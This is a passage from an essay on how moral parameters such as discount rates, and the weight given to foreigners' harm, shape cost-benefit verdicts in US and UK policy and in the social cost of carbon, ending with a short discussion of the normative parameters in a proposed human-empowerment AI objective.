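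The usual objection to reporting a range is that decision-makers want one answer and will take the central figure whatever else the report contains. The US carbon cost gives this objection some support, since the EPA published results for three discount rates but the commonly cited figure is $190. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) reports that climate modellers combine their forecasts into one partly because they believe policymakers need a single forecast. That belief doesn't show what policymakers can use. In one of the experiments Lempert described, people preferred results across the whole range of probabilities to a single ranking.

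The analyst can reduce the risk by leaving out the central column, so that readers have no middle figure to take. If the law requires one number, the analyst can print the switching value beside it. An official can also give the public a single decision and state the value judgement behind it.

### American rules in late 2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, publishes the two main American guides. Circular A-4 covers regulations, and Circular A-94 covers public investment and other federal programmes. In 2025 the Trump administration reinstated older versions of both.

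The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January, required a return to the 2003 edition of Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, OMB made the change in February. The 2023 edition had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 but to most final rules only since 1 January 2025. An agency could therefore propose a rule using a 2% discount rate and finalise it using 3% and 7%, although the rule's switching value would have stayed the same.

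The revoked guidance explained its 2% figure well. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) starts from 1.7%, the average inflation-adjusted return on ten-year government debt over 30 years, and adds 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation. Readers can check the sum and see the choices behind it, such as the 30-year period and the use of government debt.

The 2003 circular's two rates are 3%, which approximates the return savers get on government debt, and 7%, which approximates the pre-tax return on private capital. Disagreement over which rate to use is therefore about whether a rule displaces consumption or investment, not about how much future people matter. For rules with important effects on later generations, an agency may also use a lower positive rate.

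The circular also says that if plausible assumptions reverse the sign of the net benefits or the ranking of the options, the agency should do further analysis to find out which assumption is more appropriate. This is good advice for a forecast, but for ρ the agency would do better to report both results and the switching value.

In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of that circular. The restored version, *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, uses 7% as its standard rate and asks analysts to show how results change at other rates. It also encourages them to report a project's internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which its benefits equal its costs. For an ordinary investment, this rate is the switching value. A project with a large clean-up cost at the end, like the mine, can have two such rates, and an analyst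 should report both.

OMB (2026) issued new discount rates in March for the calendar year, but they apply only to lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness analyses. An analyst looking for the current rate could easily use them by mistake for a regulation or a benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

### When 3% and 7% give opposite verdicts

There seems to be no systematic count of how often American rules pass at one of the two discount rates and fail at the other. A simple calculation shows which rules are most sensitive to the choice of rate. In the table, society pays $1 at the start, and the right-hand column gives the total undiscounted benefits for which a rule passes at 3% and fails at 7%.

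| When the benefits arrive | Benefits per $1 of cost |
|---|---|
| Evenly over 10 years | $1.17 to $1.42 |
| Evenly over 20 years | $1.34 to $1.89 |
| All at once after 50 years | $4.38 to $29.46 |

If costs and benefits arrive in the same years and in the same proportion, the two discount rates always lead to the same verdict. The choice of rate therefore matters little for many short-lived rules, but it can easily change the verdict on a climate rule.

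Fuel economy standards fall between these cases, because buyers pay more for the car up front and save on fuel over the following years. When the first Trump administration relaxed the standards in 2020, its agencies estimated the net benefit of doing so at about −$13 billion with a 3% discount rate and +$16 billion with a 7% rate.

### British rules in late 2026

According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted the Green Book, many English local authorities require it, and charities may have to follow it when they bid for central government money.

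HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanied the February 2026 edition, set a rate of 3.5% above inflation for short-term proposals and supplied a table of discount factors so that every department would apply the rate in the same way. The later cut in the headline rate to 3% raises the value of the project that returns 500 in 40 years from 26 to 53.

According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, the government commissioned a review of the discount rate to make sure it was taking a fair view of the long-term benefits of transformational investments. HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* covers sensitivity analysis of the discount rate, when to avoid discounting, and dual discounting, which applies different rates to different kinds of benefit.

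Earlier editions of the Green Book recommended switching values as part of sensitivity analysis. But because the Treasury sets one discount rate for everyone, a project team is more likely to calculate a switching value for a forecast, such as construction costs, than for the discount rate. The Treasury made an exception in 2008 for projects that transfer a lot of wealth between generations. It asked for a second calculation that removed the 0.5% for pure time preference (ρ), which lowered the starting rate from 3.5% to 3%. Only ρ differs between the two calculations, so readers can see how much the result depends on that moral judgement.

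### Manski on two American climate reports

Manski's September 2026 paper examines what happens when public reports leave out the quantities that readers need to compare policies. He uses the term *dueling certitudes* for contradictory predictions that opposing sides make with confidence from different assumptions. His examples are two American reports on climate change from 2025.

In July, the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists known for disputing mainstream climate research. They accepted that the world is warming but warned that "excessively aggressive mitigation policies could prove more detrimental than beneficial". In September, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report by sixteen researchers. They endorsed the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, which was the agency's legal basis for regulating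 emissions until early 2026.

Manski criticises the Academies' report for describing the harm from climate change almost entirely in words and for not discussing the cost of cutting emissions. The report also mentions uncertainty many times but rarely measures it. Readers learn that emissions do harm, but they can't use the report to compare a strict regulation with a mild one.

This criticism is partly about the committee's task, which was to say whether emissions endanger the public. A committee can answer that question without estimating what any remedy would cost. But people who cite the answer when arguing over how much to cut emissions also need the costs.

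The Department of Energy's report measures some of the uncertainty and gives advice that depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Above 4.5°C, the case for immediate and aggressive controls becomes stronger. At the traditional value of 3°C, some action is justified, though mostly later this century. Below 2°C, no controls are economically justifiable.

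These thresholds depend on a moral parameter, the discount rate, which the passage that Manski quotes doesn't give. A lower rate would justify controls at a lower sensitivity, so a reader who holds ρ = 0 can't tell whether the 2°C threshold applies to them. A map of the best policy over both climate sensitivity and the discount rate would make the advice usable.

Manski also says the report's balanced passages conflict with its persistent effort to portray mainstream research as biased towards drastic policies. The report argues against regulating American vehicle emissions because the effect on the global climate would be too small to measure. Manski notes that mainstream researchers have long used the same fact to argue for joint action by all countries.

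He would have both sides put numbers on the cost of cutting emissions, the damage from warming and the uncertainty in each, so that readers could compare moderate and aggressive policies. He would treat the discount rate as an interval, as he did in his study with DeCanio and Sanstad. A critic could still reject that study's damage estimates or high baseline emissions, but would then be disputing a specific number.

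Manski expects this to make discussion more productive, though not to end disagreement about science or values. He does not test that expectation. Two sides could also carry on the same dispute by each choosing its own damage estimates.

### Signs of a bad report

Sensitivity auditing offers a full checklist for examining a model, but readers can find several common faults in a report without access to the model.

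- The headline comes from one end of the range. Kuruc and McFadden's figure of $122,837 a year for an average American's meat depends on a species weight of 1. At a weight of 0.002, their model implies about $290. They state the weight and test lower ones, but a news story that repeated only the first figure would mislead its readers.
- The range has no reasons. "We varied the discount rate from 2% to 4%" doesn't tell readers who defends those limits or why the analyst left out 1% and 5%.
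- The report calls a split verdict "uncertain". The project that returns 500 in 40 years gains 126 at 2% and loses 67 at 7%, and neither result is in doubt if the forecasts are right. Calling the verdict uncertain suggests that officials should wait for more research, when they need to make a moral choice.
- The report treats a share of the range as a probability. The same project passes at 78% of the rates between 1% and 5%, but at only 52% of those between 1% and 7%. Neither figure is the chance that the project is worth doing, because the analyst can change it by moving a limit.

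## Whether the dispute moves from the value to the range

If an analyst can turn a pass rate of 52% into 78% by moving one limit, anyone who cares about the result has a reason to argue about the limit. A sceptic can turn this into a general objection to analysing decisions over a range:

1. The verdict depends on the bounds of the range.
2. No neutral fact fixes the bounds.
3. The parties can foresee which bounds will help them.
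4. They will therefore fight over the bounds as hard as they fought over the value.

On this view, two sides who used to argue about whether the discount rate should be 2% or 5% will now argue about whether 5% belongs in the range, and the extra analysis will have achieved nothing.

### When a bound is worth fighting over

The project that costs 100 now and returns 500 in 40 years passes at every rate from 1% to 3%, because its switching rate is about 4.1%. Raising the top of the range to 4% changes nothing, but raising it to 5% splits the verdict. Raising it further to 7% has no effect because the verdict is already split. Lowering the bottom from 1% to zero also makes no difference, since the project passes at every rate below 4.1%.

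A bound is worth disputing only when the switching value lies between the rival proposals for it. Suppose a residents' group proposes a range of 1% to 3% and a taxpayers' group proposes 1% to 7%. The difference matters for this project because its switching rate, 4.1%, lies between 3% and 7%. It would not matter for a project with a switching rate of 9%, which passes at every rate in both ranges, or for one with a switching rate of 2.5%, which passes at some rates in each range and fails at others.

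To keep the argument short, an analyst can have the parties record their ranges and reasons, then find the switching value and ask them to discuss only the bounds that affect the verdict. By then the parties know which bounds would favor them, so some of their arguments will be opportunistic. Comparing these arguments with the reasons recorded earlier helps others notice the opportunistic ones.

### Whether a neutral fact can fix the bounds

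The Obama administration published carbon values at several discount rates partly because "no consensus exists" on the right rate across generations, according to the EPA's *Social Cost of Carbon Fact Sheet* (2016). The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* also reports no consensus. A lack of consensus is a good reason to use a range, but it doesn't determine the range's endpoints.

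A dispute in 2025 was about which discount rates are acceptable. Researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran a carbon model called GIVE at higher discount rates, which they justified by the returns on other investments. Two researchers at Resources for the Future, the think tank that helped build the model, called rates such as 5% "inappropriately high". The Cato Institute, which describes the exchange, replies that in economics, any discount rate is as legitimate as any other.

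The federal government had used 5% as the top of its range under Obama, and did so again in 2021. Interest rates had fallen since the government first chose 5%, which is a reason to lower a rate taken from markets, but not to exclude 5% for someone who reaches it through a high ρ or η.

Cato's reply goes too far, though, because some reasons for excluding a rate don't depend on a moral position. Resources for the Future objected that the 7% rate used in Trump's first term was inconsistent with what the underlying models produce, probably because the models express climate damage as lost consumption, while 7% approximates the return on private capital. Someone who cares little about future generations could accept this correction and openly defend a high ρ instead.

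Other arguments for a bound rely on counting experts. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Joint SCC Comments to NHTSA*, submitted to the American road safety agency, claims that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" a global social cost of carbon based on a discount rate of 3% or less. But almost a third of the economists in the 2014 survey would accept 4.5%, and a count of experts can't show that a minority view is mistaken.

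Evidence and logic can therefore remove some rates from the range, but they don't settle the moral disagreement about ρ and η. Other governments' choices show how wide the remaining range is. Resources for the Future reports that Canada used a carbon value of $38 for 2020, based on a 3% rate, while Germany used $218 for 2016, based on a declining rate and a method that weights harm differently depending on who suffers it.

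### Whether the parties can tell which bounds help them

People arguing over a carbon value can usually tell which inputs favour their side. A higher discount rate lowers the value, which makes it harder for a rule that cuts emissions to pass. Large sums are at stake. The Mercatus Center, which studies regulation, cites a count of at least 83 regulatory proceedings under Obama that used a carbon or methane value. It puts their combined cost at between $447 billion and $561 billion.

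When the first Trump administration proposed a weaker replacement for Obama's rule on power plants, the environmental law group ELPC complained that the government's low value for carbon "significantly skews" the calculation in the replacement's favour. Anyone could see without running a model that a low value would have this effect.

The effect of other parameters is harder to predict. Raising η can strengthen or weaken the case for a climate policy, depending on who would suffer the damage. A general discount rate applies to hospitals, dams and railways as well as to emissions. A party that wants a 7% rate to stop a climate rule may also stop a nuclear power station it wants the government to build.

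A narrow range is not always a tactic. Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz had suggested that modellers who assess only part of the uncertainty have political motives. *Whether environmental modellers are wrong*, a 2014 reply on PLOS Blogs, offered more ordinary explanations, such as a lack of time, computing power, statistical skill or imagination. The writer, who studied uncertainty in environmental models, added that modellers may need tactful persuasion to widen their ranges and that accusations would not help. The reply concerns scientific uncertainty, but an analyst who leaves out ρ = 0 may also have an ordinary reason, such as having copied the range from last year's report.

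### What each decision rule rewards

Parties who know which bounds help them will exaggerate only if exaggeration works, which depends on the rule for combining their views. Suppose three parties favour discount rates of 1%, 2% and 7%, and must decide whether to fund the project that returns 500 for 100.

| Rule | If all three are honest | If the 7% party claims 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mean rate | 3.3%, so they fund it | 4.3%, so they reject it |
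| Use the median rate | 2%, so they fund it | 2%, so they fund it |
| Act only if all agree | They reject it | They reject it |
| Minimise the largest regret | They fund it | They fund it |

If the parties use the mean, a party can gain by exaggerating. The 7% party can get the project rejected by claiming 10%. The 1% party can then save the project by claiming zero, which lowers the mean to 4%, until the 7% party claims 11%. By then, two of the parties are claiming numbers they don't believe.

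With the median, the 7% party could claim 10% or 50% and the result would still be 2%. It could move the median only by claiming less than 2%, which would take the result further from what it wants. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied the general case, assuming that each party likes a value less the further it lies from its favourite, in either direction. He proved that any rule that uses only the parties' reported favourites, treats all parties alike and never rewards a false report must take a median, either of the reports alone or of the reports together with some fixed values chosen in advance.

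Heal and colleagues also report a theoretical result that favours the median. If a group votes repeatedly on ρ and its members anticipate later votes, the group should settle on the median opinion. The median is 0.5% among the surveyed economists but zero among the philosophers, so the value chosen depends on who votes. A party that can't gain by exaggerating its view may therefore still gain by recruiting others who share it. If two more groups that favour 7% join the three parties, the median rises from 2% to 7%.

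The median also works best for a single parameter, because separate medians for ρ and η can give a pair of values that nobody holds, as they did for the surveyed philosophers.

Requiring unanimity gives the party at each extreme a veto. The 7% party can block the project without exaggerating. The 1% party has the same power over schemes with late costs, such as a mine that is expensive to clean up. A party can also withhold consent from a project it likes to win a concession on something else.

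Minimax regret can give most of the influence to one end of the range. At a 1% discount rate, rejecting the project loses 236. Funding it loses at most the 100 it costs, however high the rate, so minimax regret favors funding. The 7% party therefore gains nothing by claiming 10%. To change the choice, it would have to get both 1% and 2% excluded from the range, because rejecting the project still loses 126 at 2%.

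The low end of the range also largely determined the choice in the climate study by DeCanio and his co-authors. Under this rule, a party that wants weaker climate policy should argue against the lowest rate in the range, and a party that wants stronger policy should propose an even lower one.

### The history of the American carbon value

The US social cost of carbon offers a practical test because the government has changed it so often. In 2009, two White House offices set up an interagency group to produce values that every agency could use. The group ran three climate models at discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. EPA's archived page *Climate Change* gives the resulting values for a tonne emitted in 2020 as $68, $46 and $13, in 2011 dollars. The choice of discount rate alone changed the value by a factor of five.

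In March 2017, President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that his administration kept the same models but changed two assumptions, counting only harm within the United States and using discount rates of 3% and 7%.

The Biden administration revived the Interagency Working Group on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (2021), which returned to the values of 2013 and 2016 as a temporary measure in February 2021. The central estimate appears as $42, $50 or $51, depending on whether a document uses 2007, 2018 or 2020 dollars. The EPA then adopted new models and lower discount rates, which raised the central value to $190.

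| Administration | Discount rates | Harm counted | Usual figure for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Worldwide | $42 |
| Trump, first term | 3%, 7% | United States | $7 or less |
| Biden, from 2021 | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Worldwide | $51 |
| Biden's EPA, from 2023 | 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% | Worldwide | $190 |
| Trump, since 2025 | No standard value | United States, if any | None |

Some of this supports the sceptic. Each administration published results at more than one rate, and each chose rates that suited its policy. The ranges also moved apart. Obama's range and the range from Trump's first term overlapped between 3% and 5%, but the highest rate Biden's EPA used was below the lowest rate Trump had used.

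### How much of the change came from discounting

GAO compares the Obama and Trump values of the social cost of carbon for 2020 at the same 3% discount rate, in 2018 dollars, and finds a fall from $50 to $7, all of it from ignoring harm outside the United States. Raising the rate to 7% then cut the value by another factor of about seven, to roughly $1. The Cato Institute blames the discount rate for most of the swings in the official value, but this is wrong about the first swing, the one from Obama to Trump, at least for the figures people usually quote.

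The later increase had several causes. Cato ran the GIVE model, one of the models behind the EPA's figure of $190, at both the old and the new rate. From its results we can roughly separate the steps, although the dollar amounts come from slightly different years.

| Assumptions | Value per tonne in 2020 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Old models, American harm, 3% | $7 | |
| Old models, worldwide harm, 3% | $50 | 7.1 |
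| GIVE, worldwide harm, 3% | $78 | 1.6 |
| GIVE, worldwide harm, 2% | $183 | 2.3 |

Starting from Trump's higher figure of $7, counting harm to foreigners raised the value about three times as much as lowering the discount rate did. Starting from his figure of about $1, which used a 7% discount rate, lowering the rate had the larger effect, raising the value by a factor of roughly 16 (7 × 2.3). Cato's explanation is therefore right only for the $1 figure.

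The weight given to a foreigner's loss relative to an American's, w, is also a moral parameter. The Trump administration's main estimates set w at zero, the Obama and Biden administrations' set it at one, and none used a value in between. On GAO's figures, a tonne of carbon dioxide does $7 of harm to Americans and $43 to everyone else, so its social cost is 7 + 43w dollars. A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $25 a tonne is therefore worth having if w is above about 0.42.

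Another Cato Institute article argues that Americans pay for emissions rules and should be able to see the benefits to the United States. Resources for the Future counters that the domestic method ignores how damage abroad spills over into the United States and how other countries respond to American policy. That objection is partly factual, because if American cuts persuade other countries to make their own, Americans gain from the worldwide approach even if w is zero. An agency could satisfy Cato's request by reporting both the domestic and the worldwide figures.

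The dispute over w doesn't change the verdict on every rule. For Obama's proposed limits on carbon from power plants, the EPA estimated worldwide climate benefits of $31 billion in 2030. PBS's *Why the benefits of the EPA's new carbon rule outweigh the costs* argued that the rule would still pay off if the government counted only benefits to Americans. This is plausible, because burning less coal also reduces local air pollution. If that is right, the two sides could have disagreed completely about w and still both approved the rule.

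### Whether to count the harm at all

In January 2025, Trump disbanded the interagency group again and told the EPA to consider abandoning the carbon value. In May, Clark (2025), the White House's acting head of regulation, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. He wrote that agencies would need to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their cases. He told agencies that had to consider emissions to do the minimum the law required and normally count only effects within the United States. Even if a court required them to estimate the quantity of emissions, they were not to convert the harm to dollars.

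Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure. The guidance soon affected the EPA's proposal to repeal Biden's limits on power plants. The proposal's economic analysis put no price on the additional emissions, according to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*.

Clark argued that comparing very uncertain dollar figures with more concrete costs misleads the public. The uncertainties he listed include future economic growth, population, technology and "what appropriate discount rates to use". Disagreement about a moral parameter thus became a reason to leave out the harm it applies to.

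The reasoning is weak, because leaving the harm out has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. Zero is lower than any main estimate in the table, including the $1 from Trump's first term. Being unsure whether a tonne does $1 or $190 of harm is no reason to act as though it does none.

Agencies can also avoid choosing a figure by calculating a break-even point. For the few remaining cases, Clark told them to follow the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, which recommends this method when an important benefit is hard to price. An agency that wants to repeal a rule costing $25 for each tonne it prevents could report that the repeal is worthwhile only if a tonne does less than $25 of harm.

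The argument over whether to count the harm at all is older than the official range, so the dispute did not move steadily from the value to the range, then to harm to foreigners, and then to whether to count the harm. In 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court sent a rule back partly because the agency had acknowledged the uncertainty about climate benefits but hadn't given them a monetary value. Agencies generally began using carbon values after that decision. In the guidance, Clark anticipates similar rulings and directs agencies to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to apply an appeals court's ruling in other cases.

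The American record confirms that people will fight over a range when one side chooses it alone. It can't show what would happen if the opposing sides first agreed on a range and a decision rule, because they never did. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that some members of Congress doubted that the method followed federal guidance, while others thought the estimates were outdated and too low.

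### Why arguing about a range may still be better

One reply to the sceptic is that fewer decisions stay contested. Cato ran GIVE with various values of ρ and η from the literature and got carbon values from $39 to $279 a tonne. A measure that cuts emissions for less than $39 a tonne is worth taking on all of those views, and one that costs more than $279 is worth taking on none. If the parties also disagree about whether to count harm to foreigners, and the American share of the harm is about a seventh, as in the older models, the lower limit falls to about $6. The contested range is then wide, but the parties can still approve a $5 measure and reject a $300 one without settling either question.

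However, the number of settled decisions is not a good measure of success. A government might settle a hundred small decisions this way and still be divided over its largest climate rule. Discounting also matters most when benefits come late, so the contested decisions will include many of those that most affect future people.

A second reply is that the parties can set the bounds before particular cases arise, when they don't yet know which projects each bound will help. This works reasonably well for a general discount rate, which applies to projects each party likes and projects it dislikes. It works less well for a carbon value, because a higher value almost always favours stricter rules. The interagency group published its first values in 2010, before agencies had written most of the rules that used them, but both sides could already see whom a high value would help.

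Early bounds also help only if they last. Trump withdrew the official values by executive order in both of his terms. A law would be harder to change. New bounds could also take effect only after the next election, so that the people who choose them don't know who will use them.

The third reply is that excluding a value is much harder to justify than preferring one. Someone who argues for a 2% rate only has to explain why they prefer it, but to exclude 5% they have to explain why nobody could reasonably hold it. Many people who disagree about the best rate don't disagree about which rates are reasonable, since the experts in the surveys typically accepted a range. Others can also check reasons given in public, and may find, for example, that a rate specialists call inadmissible was official policy a few years earlier.

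But giving reasons constrains people only if someone can reject a bad one. A court can do that, and so can a legislature that has to approve the range. Cato suggests that voters in 2024 implicitly chose a high discount rate, and thinks an election is no worse a way to set the rate than leaving it to experts. Voters were choosing between candidates on many issues, though, and few can have been thinking about ρ.

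### Control over the options and the parameters

A party that loses the argument about the bounds can try to change other parts of the analysis. Suppose the residents and the taxpayers agree on a range of 1% to 3%, and the 100-for-500 project passes throughout it. The taxpayers' group then adds the option of investing the 100 at 5% and paying out the proceeds, about 704, after 40 years. This option costs the same as the project and pays more on the same date, so it beats the project at every discount rate.

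Adding this option is fair if the government would set the money aside for 40 years. If it wouldn't, the new option is only a way of blocking the project. A supporter can use the opposite tactic and leave out a cheaper scheme that would do the same job. Both tactics are harder to spot than a strange discount rate, because readers look at the listed options more often than they ask which ones are missing.

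The choice of which parameters to vary can matter even more. Obama's officials varied the discount rate and said that no consensus existed on it. They kept the weight on harm to foreigners fixed, which affected the value more than moving from a 3% rate to 2.5% or 5%. A reader could easily have mistaken the range of discount rates for a full account of the moral disagreement. The survey-based range that Heal and his co-authors proposed would have represented views about the future better, but it would still have left out the dispute about foreigners.

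A partial remedy is to let each party add one option and one parameter to the analysis, as well as a value to the range. The analyst can then report which additions change the verdict. This makes the analysis longer, and an opponent who benefits from delay will use every addition allowed. But it at least directs the argument to the question that divides the parties. It is better for them to argue openly about whether harm to people in Bangladesh should count than to quote $7 and $50 at each other.

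### Normative parameters in an AI system's objective

The same questions arise when designers write moral parameters into an AI system. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a system that would try to increase people's power, measured by how many different goals they could achieve. Its objective has six normative parameters. Two are discount factors, and the others set how much the system favours reliable ways of achieving goals and how strongly it avoids inequality between people, inequality over time and uncertainty. They use axioms to restrict the parameters' ranges, for example by requiring aversion to inequality between people to be above zero. They also suggest some specific values, including 2 for the preference for reliability.

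The parameter for inequality between people shows how much the choice of value could matter. Suppose everyone can choose between two goals, and the system could take away one person's choice to give others more power. If the parameter is 1, the system will not do this to benefit one other person, however much they would gain. At 3 it will not do it for seven others, however much they would gain, and at 10 it will not do it for 1,023. A developer who set the parameter would be choosing for everyone the system affects, and a user might pick whatever value favours their own requests. Taking the median of many people's answers would discourage exaggeration, but someone would still have to decide whom to ask. Whoever chooses could first vary the parameter over the values that people defend and publish which of the system's actions change.
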